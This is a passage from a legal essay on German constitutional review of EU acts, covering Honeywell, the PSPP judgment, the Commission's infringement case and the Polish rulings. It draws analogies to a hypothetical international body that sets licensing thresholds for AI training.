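Mangold passed because of that structural condition. The judges said that even if the EU Court of Justice had reasoned badly, it had created no new power for the Union, since the Council, with a German representative taking part, had already adopted the ban on age discrimination in a directive. The Federal Constitutional Court indicated that it would decide otherwise if EU judges, without any such legislation, developed a principle that shifted powers to the Union and imposed duties on citizens that interfered with their fundamental rights,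 since this would amount to creating a new competence. It also suggested that Germany could compensate people who had relied on a statute that EU law later displaced, which makes it easier to tolerate an occasional doubtful ruling from the EU Court of Justice.

Reactions to the Honeywell order were mixed. In *Zur Honeywell-Entscheidung des BVerfG vom 6.7.2010*, Pechstein observed that the Court had clearly cut back a power of control it had claimed for decades, and had eased its relationship with the EU Court of Justice. He also reported a worry that the power was now only a rhetorical façade. People had already wondered after the Lisbon ruling whether the Court would again threaten more than it was prepared to do, according to *German Federal Constitutional Court* (2011), a comment on the Honeywell order. Ten years after Honeywell, the PSPP ruling showed that the worry about a façade was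 wrong.

### Identity review and the Italian arrest warrant

Identity review is much narrower in scope, but much stricter within that scope. It protects the human dignity core of fundamental rights under Article 1 and the basic principles of democracy, the rule of law, the social state and the federal state under Article 20. The protection of democracy covers the powers that the Maastricht and Lisbon rulings reserve for the Bundestag, such as control of the budget.

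The leading example began in 1992, when an appeal court in Florence sentenced a US citizen in his absence to 30 years in prison for taking part in a criminal organisation and for importing and possessing cocaine. He said he had not known about the proceedings (Völkerrechtsblog, *A new Solange judgment from Germany*, 2016). German authorities arrested him in 2014 on a European arrest warrant, which EU states use to request suspects and convicted people from each other.

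The Italian prosecutors had ticked a box on the warrant form promising him a retrial or an appeal with new evidence, but had left out the deadline for requesting it. When the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf asked for more information, the prosecutors replied that he could apply within thirty days to have the appeal period reopened, and that a new trial would follow if an Italian judge agreed. They did not say whether he had known the date of the original trial. He objected that Italian appeal courts normally decide on the case file and hear new evidence only in exceptional cases. The Düsseldorf judges allowed the extradition anyway, reasoning that new evidence was "in any case not impossible".

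The Constitutional Court reversed that decision and sent the case back. According to the Court's *Headnotes to the order of the Second Senate of 15 December 2015* (2015), the rule that the state may punish only individual guilt is part of Germany's constitutional identity, and German authorities must not help other states to violate human dignity. How thoroughly a German court must investigate depends on what the person facing extradition puts forward. The Court's press release on the order, *Protection of fundamental rights in individual cases is ensured* (2016), explains that any criminal penalty requires proof of the offence and of the offender's guilt in proper proceedings. Sarmiento's *Awakenings* (2016) notes that the Court had never before applied identity review to a case that EU law fully covered.

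Solange II had seemed to rule this out, since it looks only at the general level of European protection. Under identity review, a single failure of that protection is enough, because the Court guarantees the protected core "without reservations and in every individual case". The Court limits the number of such cases by setting stricter admissibility requirements for complaints that invoke constitutional identity.

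| | Ultra vires review | Identity review |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the body act outside its transferred powers? | Does the act touch the core in Articles 1 and 20? |
| Seriousness of the breach | Manifest and structurally significant | Any breach of the core, even in one case |
| Tolerance for the EU Court of Justice's errors | Yes, up to the point of arbitrariness | None where the protected core is at stake |
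| Possible cure | A treaty amendment that supplies the missing power, with a new German act of approval | No amendment of the treaty or the Basic Law |
| Main example | PSPP judgment, 2020 | Extradition order, 2015 |

A lower licensing threshold for AI training would be very unlikely to violate human dignity. An identity challenge would have to argue that the Bundestag had lost too much of its substantive power, and losing one technical power would hardly be enough. Ultra vires review is therefore the more realistic risk for such a body, since a company or voter would need to show only that the body had seriously exceeded its mandate.

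### The OMT case

The dispute over the European Central Bank's powers began during the euro debt crisis. In September 2012, the bank announced that it was prepared to buy the bonds of struggling euro states on the secondary market, from investors rather than from the governments. It called the plan Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT) and has never used it.

The EU treaties give the Union exclusive power over monetary policy in the euro area, while the member states keep economic policy and only coordinate it at European level. Article 123 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also forbids central banks to finance governments. Complainants in Germany argued that rescuing states by buying their bonds was economic policy. On 14 January 2014, the Constitutional Court suspended the case and referred two questions to the EU Court of Justice, its first referral to that court.

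The EU Court of Justice answered on 16 June 2015, in Gauweiler, that the plan was lawful. It classified measures mainly by their objectives and instruments, and treated the plan's effects on economic policy as indirect. It also relied on safeguards against disguised financing of governments. For example, the central bank must not announce particular purchases beforehand, because a government that knew its bonds had a guaranteed buyer would have less reason to keep its finances in order.

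The Constitutional Court accepted this answer in its judgment of 21 June 2016 and found no manifest breach, provided the central bank kept to the conditions. But the judges expressed serious doubts, because the EU Court of Justice had taken the bank's stated objective as fact without checking the assumptions behind it. In their view, an institution can in practice decide how far its own powers reach if it has broad discretion, nobody questions its declared aims and the courts review its decisions only lightly. In 2020 the judges quoted this criticism at length and based their decision on it.

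The OMT judgment also settled how voters must frame such a complaint. They must argue that the German government or the Bundestag neglected its responsibility for integration, by implementing the EU act or by failing to oppose it, because they cannot challenge the act itself.

### The PSPP and the Weiss judgment

Unlike OMT, the Public Sector Purchase Programme (PSPP) was put into practice. The European Central Bank announced it in January 2015, when inflation was far below the bank's target of just under 2%. The euro area's central banks bought bonds of governments and other public bodies from investors. The extra money was supposed to encourage lending, consumption and investment, and so raise prices. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release on the judgment, *ECB decisions on the Public Sector Purchase Programme exceed EU competences* (2020), these purchases had reached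 about €2.09 trillion by 8 November 2019, roughly four fifths of everything bought under the wider asset purchase programme.

More than 1,700 people brought complaints in four sets of proceedings. They argued that the programme was economic policy and that it financed governments in breach of Article 123. On 18 July 2017, the Constitutional Court again referred questions to the EU Court of Justice. This time it said plainly that that court should consider the programme's effects as well as its aims. In its view, economic policy effects were not "indirect" if the bank intended or knowingly accepted them and they weighed at least as much as the monetary aim.

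The EU Court of Justice disagreed in its Weiss judgment of 11 December 2018. It said the treaties do not separate monetary and economic policy absolutely. A central bank can influence prices only by changing interest rates and the terms on which banks lend, which always affects governments, companies and savers too. If the bank were barred from measures with foreseeable economic effects, it could not do its job, especially when deflation threatened.

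It then examined whether the programme was proportionate, meaning suitable for its aim and no more burdensome than it had to be. Because monetary policy requires complex technical judgements, it gave the bank broad discretion and looked only for manifest errors:

- On suitability, the bank had relied on studies and on the practice of other central banks, which showed that large purchases could raise inflation.
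- On necessity, nothing suggested that lower interest rates, purchases of private assets alone or a smaller programme would have worked as well. The programme was also temporary and capped.
- On the balance of interests, the bank had taken enough precautions against losses, for instance by sharing only a small part of them between the national central banks.

The question of what would happen if the central banks shared all losses was hypothetical, so the EU Court of Justice declined to answer it.

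### The judgment of 5 May 2020

The Second Senate ruled by seven votes to one after a two-day hearing, which the European Central Bank chose not to attend. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Judgment of the Second Senate of 5 May 2020* (2020) repeat that the EU Court of Justice's interpretations normally bind German judges, unless they are "not comprehensible" and therefore objectively arbitrary. The mandate that German parliaments approved for the EU Court of Justice does not cover arbitrary rulings, so such rulings lack the democratic legitimacy needed to bind anyone in Germany.

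The judges found that Weiss had crossed this line. They reasoned that the treaties define the central bank's mandate broadly and the EU Court of Justice reads it generously. Proportionality review is meant to compensate by checking that a measure does not intrude too far on matters that belong to the member states. This works only if someone identifies the effects on those matters and weighs them against the monetary benefit. In Weiss, the EU judges had left out every economic effect except the risk of losses. In the German judges' view, the review therefore weighed nothing against the benefit, and the bank could choose any instrument it thought suitable, even one with a slim benefit and great collateral damage.

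In paragraph 136 the judges said that the bank had thereby acquired a limited competence to decide on its own competences, which Germany may not grant. They also thought Weiss inconsistent with the EU Court of Justice's own practice. In cases on indirect discrimination, the free movement of goods or state aid, that court considers a measure's actual effects as well as its aim.

The judgment's own concessions weaken this reasoning. German courts test proportionality in three steps: suitability, necessity and appropriateness, which is the weighing of benefits against burdens. The Constitutional Court acknowledged in paragraph 126 that the EU Court of Justice does not, as a rule, carry out the third step, and conceded in paragraph 156 that combining broad discretion with light review may well match EU case law in other fields. It is therefore hard to call the EU Court's ruling in Weiss arbitrary,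 since it followed that court's usual approach. The German judges replied that this approach is too weak when the limits of an institution's powers are at stake, because it would let the institution extend them little by little. That is a good argument for a stricter test. But the Honeywell order requires German judges to respect the EU Court's own methods and to tolerate rulings they would not have made, and the 2020 majority did not show very convincingly that Weiss was worse than that.

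Since Weiss no longer bound them on this point, the judges examined the central bank's decisions themselves. They had no quarrel with the inflation target or, in principle, with buying bonds to reach it. They found, however, that the decisions only asserted that inflation was too low and that no milder means existed. They contained no forecast of the economic side effects and no explanation of why the benefits justified them. The Court listed effects that it thought the bank should have weighed:

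- Governments could borrow more cheaply, so they might put off reforms and budget cuts.
- Commercial banks could pass risky bonds to the central banks, which improved their balance sheets.
- Savers and people with private pensions lost returns, while house prices rose, especially in big cities.
- Companies that were no longer viable survived on cheap credit.
- The longer the programme lasted, the harder it would be for the central banks to end it without endangering the currency, which could make them dependent on governments.

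The Court expressly did not say how much weight each effect deserved (para 173). The bank had a margin of judgement in weighing them, but could not ignore them. Because its decisions showed no weighing, they violated the principle of proportionality in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, and were therefore outside the bank's monetary mandate and ultra vires. The judges considered the breach structurally significant because the line between monetary and economic policy determines whether an independent bank or elected governments make the decisions.

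The Court left open whether the programme was disproportionate, saying that nobody could tell until the bank had carried out a proper assessment (para 179). It therefore could not yet say whether the government and the Bundestag should have pressed for an end to the purchases.

The Constitutional Court also found no prohibited financing of governments. The judges again criticised Weiss, complaining that the EU Court of Justice had listed safeguards without checking whether they worked, and had now approved advance announcements of the monthly volume of purchases, although in Gauweiler it had treated announcements as a problem. Still, they considered its interpretation of Article 123 tenable and therefore within the margin of error allowed by Honeywell, unlike its ruling on proportionality. Two safeguards mattered most. The central banks could buy no more than 33% of any one bond issue, and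 they divided purchases between countries according to each country's share in the European Central Bank's capital, not its need for money.

The Court also found no violation in its identity review. Each national central bank mainly bought its own country's bonds, and the central banks did not share losses on them. The Court said that agreeing afterwards to share losses, on a volume of more than €2 trillion, would violate Article 79(3), because the Bundestag might then have to pay for decisions taken by others.

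The Court addressed its orders only to German institutions, since it has no power over the European Central Bank. It held that the government and the Bundestag had violated the complainants' rights under Article 38 by not challenging the lack of a proportionality assessment. Both had to work towards such an assessment, by making their legal view clear to the bank or by other means, and to keep monitoring the programme. After a transitional period of no more than three months, the Bundesbank could no longer take part in the purchases unless the European Central Bank adopted a new decision showing, in a comprehensible and substantiated manner, that the programme's aims were not disproportionate to its economic and fiscal effects. Without such a decision, the Bundesbank would also have to sell the bonds it already held, under a possibly long-term strategy coordinated with the other central banks.

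### How Germany complied

The deadline was early August 2020. The Bundesbank is the euro area's largest national central bank, so its withdrawal would have badly damaged the programme, but it did not withdraw.

The European Central Bank's Governing Council discussed the programme at its regular meeting of 3 and 4 June 2020, including the side effects of low interest rates and the risk that governments would come to rely on the purchases. According to its published account, members broadly agreed that the benefits had so far clearly outweighed the negative side effects, and they decided to continue the purchases. The Governing Council agreed on 24 June, at the Bundesbank's request, to release internal documents on its earlier deliberations on condition of confidentiality.

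The remaining steps took about a week, according to the Federal Constitutional Court's *Headnotes to the Order of the Second Senate of 29 April 2021* (2021). On 26 June the Finance Ministry received the documents and forwarded eight of them to the Bundestag the same day, writing that they met the Court's requirements. Members could read them over the following weekend in the Bundestag's Secret Records Office, and several were declassified on 29 June. On 2 July the Bundestag resolved that the bank had assessed proportionality in a comprehensible way. The governing parties had proposed the resolution together with the Free Democrats and the Greens. The AfD voted against it and Die Linke abstained. Four members from parties that supported the resolution dissented, complaining among other things that the documents were in English and partly secret.

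The Bundesbank kept buying bonds. In August 2020, a group of complainants and a separate complainant returned to the Constitutional Court and asked for orders to enforce the judgment. The group wanted to see the confidential documents. The other complainant wanted the ECB to produce and publish a proper assessment, and the Bundesbank to stop buying bonds in the meantime.

The Court rejected both applications on 29 April 2021. It held that an enforcement order may only carry out a judgment and cannot review what public bodies did after the judgment. Anyone who thought the June assessment inadequate would have to bring a new case. The judges recognised an exception for a response so poor that it equals "complete inaction", but said the applications would have failed on that ground too, making them inadmissible and in any case unfounded (Klamert 2021, *The Weiss/PSPP story*). The judges said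 that the government and the Bundestag have wide discretion over how to exercise their responsibility for integration, and that the committee meetings, a public hearing, plenary debates and the July resolution clearly went beyond doing nothing. The Court left open whether the bank's assessment met the standard of proportionality in every respect.

Bündnis Bürgerwille, the campaign group behind one application, complained in *Alliance Citizens Will regrets decision of the Federal Constitutional Court* (2021) that most of the documents were secret and that not even the judges knew them. "Most" seems too strong, since the Bundesbank listed three documents as classified in August 2020. But the complaint has some substance, because the judges did not examine the confidential papers. Their 2021 order relies on the published account of the June meeting and on the conclusions of the Ministry and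 the Bundestag. That order ended the attempt to enforce the 2020 PSPP judgment, although the European Commission later opened proceedings against Germany over the judgment, and the Court ruled again on EU borrowing and bond buying in 2022 and 2026.

A German finding that an international body has exceeded its powers can thus be very serious in law but have a modest practical result. The Court asked for an explanation and accepted that the government and the Bundestag were satisfied with the one they got. This follows from the Court's own view of its role, though it may look like a climbdown. The judges had said from the start that the government and the Bundestag should decide how to restore the limits. They could have sued in the EU Court of Justice, changed how Germany votes, proposed a treaty amendment or told German authorities not to apply the act. The Court insists only that the Bundestag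 debate the matter in plenary session.

### Why weighing and explaining matter for an expert body

Höpner (2020) describes the central bank's fault as a failure to document in its formal decisions that the purchases were proportionate. The bank corrected this fault in its reasoning and record-keeping, at least to the satisfaction of the German government and parliament, without changing the programme.

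The Court demanded such a record because the bank's independence, which the Maastricht ruling had accepted as an exception, weakens its democratic legitimacy. The courts must therefore be able to check fully whether it keeps to its mandate. Independence protects how such a body uses its powers but does not let it define how far they extend (para 143). An international AI body of scientists and engineers would probably say that its decisions are technical and that its members are best placed to judge them. Both claims might be true, as they largely were of the central bank, but they would not have answered the Court's objection in 2020.

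If the body cut its licensing threshold to a tenth of the old figure and explained only that a lower threshold makes the world safer, it would come close to repeating the bank's mistake of citing only its inflation target. A decision more likely to survive review would estimate how many more companies and universities would need a licence, what this would cost them, and how it would affect research or industrial policy that the treaty had left to the member states. It would also explain why the gain in safety justified these effects and why a smaller cut would not be enough. The body could still decide in favour of safety every time, but it would need to record its weighing when it made the decision, because in 2020 the judges looked for such weighing in the bank's decisions and public statements and found it in neither.

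Secrecy would be a harder problem for AI than for bonds. The best reason for lowering a threshold might be a test showing that a fairly small model can help someone build a weapon, and nobody would want to publish the details. The events of June 2020 suggest that the Bundestag may accept confidential evidence if its members can read it and a published account gives the main reasons. But the Constitutional Court has never held that this is enough, because in 2021 it asked only whether the German response amounted to complete inaction.

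The comparison is also legally imperfect, because the duty to weigh side effects came from Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union, which binds EU institutions. An AI body outside the Union would have no such duty unless its own treaty imposed one, and German judges might have no international court to refer questions to before ruling against it. The treaty's negotiators could address both points by requiring the body to give reasons for every change of threshold and by naming a court to review them.

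## The case for a single final court

Critics of the PSPP judgment object to its reasoning about bonds, but they also deny that any national court may decide that an act of the European Union is not binding in its own country. If the highest court in each of the 27 member states could set aside an EU rule at home, the rule would be common to all of them only as long as all 27 courts accepted it. A government that has to recover an illegal subsidy from its own steelmaker accepts this because other governments must do the same. It loses that assurance once a national court can excuse another government from the obligation.

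### What the member states promised each other

The EU Court of Justice's press office responded to the German judgment three days later, on 8 May 2020, in *Statement Following The Judgment Of The German Constitutional Court* (2020). The press office declined to comment on a national judgment but restated the Court's case law. Under that case law, a preliminary ruling, which is the Court's answer to a question from a national court, binds the court that asked. Only the EU Court of Justice may hold that an act of an EU institution violates EU law, because disagreement between national courts would endanger legal certainty and the unity of the EU legal order. The press office added that national courts must give EU law its full effect, because that is the only way to keep the member states equal.

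The EU treaties give solid support to the case for a single final court. In *The Ultra Vires Ruling*, Franz Mayer (2020), a law professor at Bielefeld University, cites Article 344 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, in which the states promised not to settle disputes about the treaties by any method the treaties do not provide. Article 267 obliges the highest national courts to refer open questions of EU law to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Germany had particular reason to remember the promise in Article 344, because the German side wanted a genuine court when governments negotiated the first European Community in the early 1950s, while French proposals leaned towards diplomatic ways of settling disputes.

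Mayer mainly asks what would happen if every member state claimed the right to review EU powers. The German judges had raised the same worry in the Honeywell order, so they made it hard to find that the EU had exceeded its powers. Thomas Giegerich, another German law professor, goes further in a paper for Jean Monnet Saar (2021), arguing that the Basic Law itself is friendly to European integration and therefore requires legal unity across the Union, which is possible only if the EU Court of Justice has the final say. On this reading, a German judge who overrides that court violates the German constitution as well as the treaties.

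### Mayer's objections to the PSPP judgment

Mayer also argues that the 2020 judgment fails by its own standards. The argument starts from the distinction between whether an institution has a power and how it uses that power. In Lopez, for example, the US Supreme Court held that the federal government lacked the power to ban guns in schools by calling the matter interstate commerce. Proportionality concerns only the use of a power that exists. Mayer's reading is favoured by the wording of Article 5(1) of the Treaty on European Union, under which conferral governs the limits of the Union's competences and proportionality governs their use.

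Mayer tests the distinction between misusing a power and lacking it with a hypothetical case in which the European Central Bank buys bonds knowing that this will destroy one country's pension system. The purchases would be wildly disproportionate, but they would still be monetary policy. If every misuse counted as a lack of power, a voting error or a breach of fundamental rights would also put an act outside the Union's competences, and German judges could review almost all EU law.

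The Constitutional Court's best answer is that judges can find the border between monetary and economic policy only by weighing a measure's effects. That difficulty is real, but a missing explanation shows at most that nobody can yet tell which side of the border a measure falls on, and the German judges themselves left open whether the programme was disproportionate. Mayer's argument is stronger here. If an AI body cut a licensing threshold without giving adequate reasons, Mayer's approach would treat the cut as a bad use of the body's power rather than a decision outside its mandate, and leave it to whichever court reviews such decisions.

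The conditions from the Honeywell order cause the judgment further trouble:

- **Structural significance.** The Court gave the bank three months to repair the fault by explaining itself. Mayer doubts that a fault so easy to repair can have shifted the balance of powers between the Union and its members.
- **Manifest breach.** Fifteen EU judges had decided Weiss, and the scholars who criticised it had not called it arbitrary. According to Mayer, the German majority cited only one article from this literature.
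- **Prior reference.** The Constitutional Court had asked about the bank's programme, but it never asked the EU judges about the fault it later found in their own answer. Its first reference on bond buying, in 2014, had said little about proportionality. An EU Advocate General, who advises the EU Court of Justice, brought the subject up in 2015.

A second reference on Weiss would have taken perhaps a year and a half, judging by the first one on the PSPP. That would have been a modest delay to avoid an open break with the Court of Justice, especially as the bank had been buying bonds since 2015. The reporting judge, Peter Huber, did not help the majority's case when he told the Süddeutsche Zeitung that the conditions for an ultra vires act would not have been met if the judges had argued in a friendlier way. Mayer takes this to mean that the majority chose the result before applying the test.

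Mayer also thinks the judges saw the programme from a German perspective. They worried about German savers and house prices, but not about families elsewhere who could now afford a mortgage, and German banks and insurers were over-represented among the experts at the hearing. A national court will always hear mostly national concerns, so this objection would hold even if the judges had reasoned impeccably. Mayer's complaint that the majority forgot about the EU judges' margin of error seems too harsh, because the majority relied on that margin when it accepted their ruling on the financing of governments.

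### The Commission's case against Germany

The European Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state that breaches EU law, even when a court committed the breach. It sends a letter of formal notice, then a reasoned opinion, and can then sue the state in the EU Court of Justice. The state can be fined if it still does not comply. Mayer reports that for a long time the Commission stopped at letters when national judges were responsible, but that this has changed. In 2018 the EU Court of Justice ruled against France over a decision by its highest administrative court.

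On 9 June 2021 the Commission sent Germany a letter of formal notice. In its announcement, reproduced by IEU Monitoring, it accused Germany of breaching the precedence of EU law by depriving Weiss of its legal effect without referring the matter back. The April 2021 order rejecting the enforcement applications had not reversed this breach. The Commission also called the German judgment a serious precedent, both for the German judges' later practice and for the highest courts of other countries. A commentary published by the DCU Brexit Institute (2021) asked why the Commission had taken thirteen months, and noted that it had put the news on about page 14 of a 25-page list of infringement cases.

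Germany replied by letter on 3 August. Kraemer, Siebelt and Chambers reported for Reuters that the government called the case unfounded, maintained that German courts had complied with EU law, and suggested a dialogue between the EU Court of Justice and the national constitutional courts. The government had taken the Constitutional Court's position into account when drafting the letter, and sent the judges a copy afterwards.

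In May 2020, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the final word on EU law "is always spoken in Luxembourg. Nowhere else." The Free Democrats in the Bundestag asked the German government whether it agreed. The government replied in *Vertragsverletzungsverfahren aufgrund des PSPP-Urteils des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (Bundesregierung, 2021) without saying yes or no. It said that the Constitutional Court's decisions bind the government, and quoted the Court's view that EU law takes precedence only because the constitution authorises it, and only within the limits of that authorisation.

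Less than four months later the Commission closed the case. It gave three reasons in the European Commission's *December infringements package* (2021):

1. Germany had formally recognised the autonomy, primacy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law, along with the Union's values.
2. Germany had recognised that the EU Court of Justice's decisions are final and binding, and that constitutional complaints in German courts cannot be used to test the legality of EU acts.
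3. The government had promised to use all means at its disposal to avoid another ultra vires finding.

These commitments look weaker on a close reading. A Bundestag staff paper of 23 December 2021 notes that the commitment on constitutional complaints matches the Constitutional Court's own case law. That commitment would not have stopped the PSPP complainants, who had challenged the inaction of German institutions. The paper adds that the promise to prevent another finding is limited, because the Court is independent and its constitutional requirements bind every German institution, including the one that made the promise.

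Giegerich (2021), in *All's well that ends well?*, read the German reply more generously. He called it a complete disavowal of the PSPP judgment and the best damage limitation available, but conceded that the government has limited means to rein in the judges. The concession matters more than the disavowal, because the government gave the Commission assurances about a court it does not control, and that court has not given up the power that caused the dispute.

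### Did the ruling encourage Poland and Romania?

Those who feared in 2020 that the PSPP judgment would be imitated had an obvious reason to worry about Poland. Its government had long been in dispute with the Union over the independence of Polish judges, and its prime minister, Mateusz Morawiecki, promptly described the judgment as one of the most important in the Union's history. On 14 July 2021 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal held that Poland need not follow interim measures of the EU Court of Justice, which had ordered the country to suspend a disciplinary chamber for judges. On 7 October, in a case that Morawiecki had started, the Tribunal rejected EU case law that lets national courts check whether judges were properly appointed. The Commission opened an infringement case against Poland over both rulings twenty days after closing its case against Germany, as Agence Europe's *European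 Commission launches new infringement proceeding against Warsaw* reports.

The timing is suggestive, but the Polish position is older. In a statement quoted in Brussels Signal's *EU's top court rules that Polish constitutional court is illegitimate* (2025), the tribunal said it had ruled the same way in 2005. That is partly right. Mayer notes that the 2005 decision, on Poland's accession treaty, proposed political solutions to conflicts between the constitution and EU law, such as amending the constitution or, in the last resort, leaving the Union. The 2021 rulings instead told Polish authorities not to apply EU rules while Poland remained a member. References to Karlsruhe in the Polish reasoning would prove little either way, since a court can cite a foreign judgment for a conclusion it reached years before. Courts in two other countries also acted before Germany's. The Czech Constitutional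 Court declared an EU judgment ultra vires in 2012, in a pensions dispute that Mayer traces mainly to rivalry between Czech courts, and Denmark's Supreme Court did something similar in 2016.

Romania supports the theory of imitation even less. In its main judgment on the Romanian Constitutional Court (joined cases C-357/19 and others, 21 December 2021), the EU Court of Justice considered rulings that threatened to reopen corruption trials. It held that ordinary courts must be free to disregard such rulings where they conflict with EU law. Those rulings dated from 2019 and earlier, so the PSPP judgment cannot have prompted them, although the Romanian court did resist another EU judgment in June 2021.

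The German and Polish cases also differ in purpose. Ulrich Maidowski, one of the German judges, told Polish colleagues in May 2020 that the Constitutional Court wanted the EU Court of Justice to exercise more control, while the Polish government wanted it to exercise less. The distinction is fair, but politicians were never likely to respect it. The PSPP judgment probably gave the Polish government a respectable example to cite, but there is much less reason to think the Polish rulings depended on it.

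The EU Court of Justice gave its fullest answer on 18 December 2025 in case C-448/23, Commission v Poland, upholding the Commission's action in full. According to the court's press release *The Polish Constitutional Court infringed several fundamental principles of EU law* (2025), Poland had disregarded the primacy, autonomy, effectiveness and uniform application of EU law and the binding effect of the court's decisions. The court held that Poland could not use its constitutional identity to escape the values it had accepted on joining, such as independent courts. It also held that Poland's Constitutional Tribunal was not an independent and impartial tribunal established by law, because parliament had elected three of its members in December 2015 to seats that the previous parliament had already filled, and the appointment of its president a year later had also broken the rules.

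That last finding has no German parallel, but the rest of the reasoning applies well beyond Poland. The EU judges held that national courts cannot unilaterally determine the limits of the Union's powers. A court with doubts may raise them only by referring a question, including doubts about the EU judges' own interpretations. Wahl (2026), in *ECJ Reprimands Polish Constitutional Court and Denies its Independence*, summarises the ruling as rejecting both identity review and ultra vires review as means of overriding the primacy of EU law. By that standard the PSPP judgment was unlawful, and any repetition would be too. The Polish tribunal replied that the EU judges had acted outside their competences and that their ruling had no effect on Polish institutions.

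### The defence of national review

Defenders of the Constitutional Court argue that the member states made the treaties, and that EU law takes precedence in Germany only as far as the German act approving them allows. Mayer answers that judges cannot interpret this act without interpreting the treaty it approves, which produces a German version of EU law beside the common one. The German and EU courts are each consistent within their own legal order. Mayer concedes that legal argument cannot settle which order comes first, and regards the question as ultimately political.

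The more persuasive argument is the Constitutional Court's own worry that a body with the last word on its powers will extend them little by little. The day after the PSPP ruling, Bert Van Roosebeke of the German think tank cep described the EU Court of Justice as reluctant to check the limits of the central bank's mandate (*Karlsruhe shows the ECB the limits*, 2020). Andreas Voßkuhle, who presided over the Constitutional Court in 2020, said that one could not be more biased than the EU judges would be in ruling on Germany's alleged infringement.

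Mayer accepts that the EU Court of Justice has at times stretched its competences to protect its own position, citing its 2014 opinion on the Union's accession to the European Convention on Human Rights. But Mayer thinks Germans exaggerate the general danger. The British government spent more than two years reviewing the Union's powers, hoping to find some to take back, and found no evidence of overreach. The charge of judging its own powers also applies to the Constitutional Court. No article of the Basic Law expressly empowers it to review EU acts. It inferred that power itself, and no other court can correct it, so moving the final say from Luxembourg to Karlsruhe would still leave the final court unsupervised.

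Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union obliges the Union to respect both the equality of the member states and their national identities, including their constitutional structures. The identity clause appears to give German review a basis in the treaty, but the EU Court of Justice invoked equality in its 2020 statement. That court accepts identity as an argument but insists on judging such claims itself. Mayer nevertheless prefers identity review to ultra vires review. A country that invokes its identity makes a claim only about itself, but an act that exceeds the Union's powers does so in every member state, so an ultra vires finding implies that all the other members are obeying an invalid rule. That is a good reason to use ultra vires review rarely, but not a sufficient reason to drop it, because identity review covers only the unamendable core of the Basic Law and would miss most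 ways in which an institution might exceed its mandate.

The defenders' last point is that the Constitutional Court consults the EU Court of Justice before it rules. Böttner (2021), in *The First Ever Ultra Vires Judgment of the German Federal Constitutional Court*, notes that the 2017 reference read much more like a request for dialogue than the 2014 one, in which the court had practically dictated the answer. Mayer credits German scepticism with leading the EU judges to develop criteria against the disguised financing of governments. Mayer also thinks the threat of an ultra vires finding can keep EU institutions careful, as long as the German court never carries it out. But institutions would soon ignore a threat they knew to be empty. The pre-2020 arrangement worked because nobody was sure whether the court would act, and neither side can restore that uncertainty by winning the argument.

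### A treaty without a court

Much of the case against German review depends on the existence of the EU Court of Justice. EU states promised to leave disputes to that court, but an AI treaty that created a body to set thresholds and no court would contain no such promise. If the Constitutional Court found that the body had exceeded its mandate, it would not contradict any international judgment, so the complaint that German judges had disobeyed a higher court would not apply. Germany might still breach the treaty, because international law does not let a state use its own law to excuse a breach.

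Worries about reciprocity would grow. Suppose the body lowered its threshold and German judges refused to apply the change. A company in Munich could then train a model without a licence when its rival in Lyon would need one. The French government would have no Commission to complain to and no court that could fine Germany. Its obvious response would be to stop enforcing the new threshold too, and a safety rule that covers only some of the laboratories capable of dangerous training may achieve very little.

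If German judges had no court to consult first, they could defer only to how the body itself, or the governments that joined the treaty, interpreted the disputed limits. No existing ruling shows whether the judges would be more lenient because they had no other court to rely on, or stricter because no one else was checking the body.

The treaty's negotiators could remove much of this uncertainty by creating a panel to decide disputes about the body's powers. Scholars and German constitutional judges have proposed separate tribunals of this kind for the European Union, and Mayer once suggested a joint court made up of members of the national constitutional courts. Mayer now considers a new institution unnecessary because the Union already has a court for the purpose, but that reason does not apply to an AI treaty. German judges could send their question to a joint panel, and Voßkuhle's complaint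 about bias would have less force against judges who did not belong to the body under review.

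## How strictly German judges should enforce the limits

The Constitutional Court's judges agree that the Court may review whether the European Union has exceeded its powers. They disagree about who may demand a review and how strict it should be. In January 2014, two of the eight judges of the Second Senate thought the Court should have turned away the complaints about the European Central Bank's OMT plan. In December 2022, one of the seven judges who decided the case on the EU's pandemic recovery fund thought the majority had avoided the question it was supposed to answer.

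### The 2014 dissents

When the Federal Constitutional Court referred the OMT plan to the EU Court of Justice, it said it was inclined to regard the plan as ultra vires. Justices Gertrude Lübbe-Wolff and Michael Gerhardt voted against the referral and would have dismissed the case as inadmissible.

In a dissent from the Federal Constitutional Court's order, Lübbe-Wolff argued that judges in a democracy may decide only by applying legal rules, because voters cannot remove them, and that these rules need to be firmer the more far-reaching and irreversible the consequences are. Lübbe-Wolff found no rule specifying what the government and the Bundestag must do when an EU body takes a power it does not have. The dissent treated this as a political choice, with possible responses ranging from leaving the monetary union to merely grumbling, as Chancellor Konrad Adenauer did when he thought the Constitutional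 Court itself had gone too far.

The majority named only one definite duty: the government and the Bundestag must deal with the problem and decide how to restore the limits. Lübbe-Wolff thought that judges who cannot say what the constitution requires may not order a debate instead. In her view, judges who expect to be unwilling to order anything serious should refuse the case at the start, because a lenient review usually ends up lending the act some legitimacy.

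The aftermath of the PSPP judgment partly bore this out, since the Court never examined whether the German response was good enough. But the European Central Bank published an account of how it had weighed the side effects, which the complainants would not have got if the judges had refused to hear them.

Lübbe-Wolff also worried that a few German judges, applying a German idea of democracy, might decide the future of a currency used in many other countries, whose people have no vote in Germany.

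Both dissenters thought the majority had created a new right to sue. Voters had used Article 38 to challenge German decisions that gave away powers belonging to the unamendable core of the Basic Law. Now they could also complain that German institutions had failed to react when an EU body exceeded its powers, even if it had not touched that core. The Court had previously admitted complaints about inaction only where the Basic Law expressly required a particular action.

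Gerhardt accepted more of the Court's case law than Lübbe-Wolff did. He agreed that if an EU act interferes with someone's own fundamental rights, the judges must check whether Germany gave the Union the necessary power, and that the Constitutional Court makes the final decision. He also agreed that any voter may complain that parliament is giving away something that even a constitutional amendment could not give away. But he thought a voter could not complain merely that an EU body had exceeded its powers, because the Basic Law gives individuals no general right to have the law obeyed. He doubted that the Honeywell conditions would limit such complaints, since people can argue endlessly about what is "manifest" or "structurally significant". He also thought an independent central bank needs some room to define the limits of its own action. The Court held nearly the opposite in 2020.

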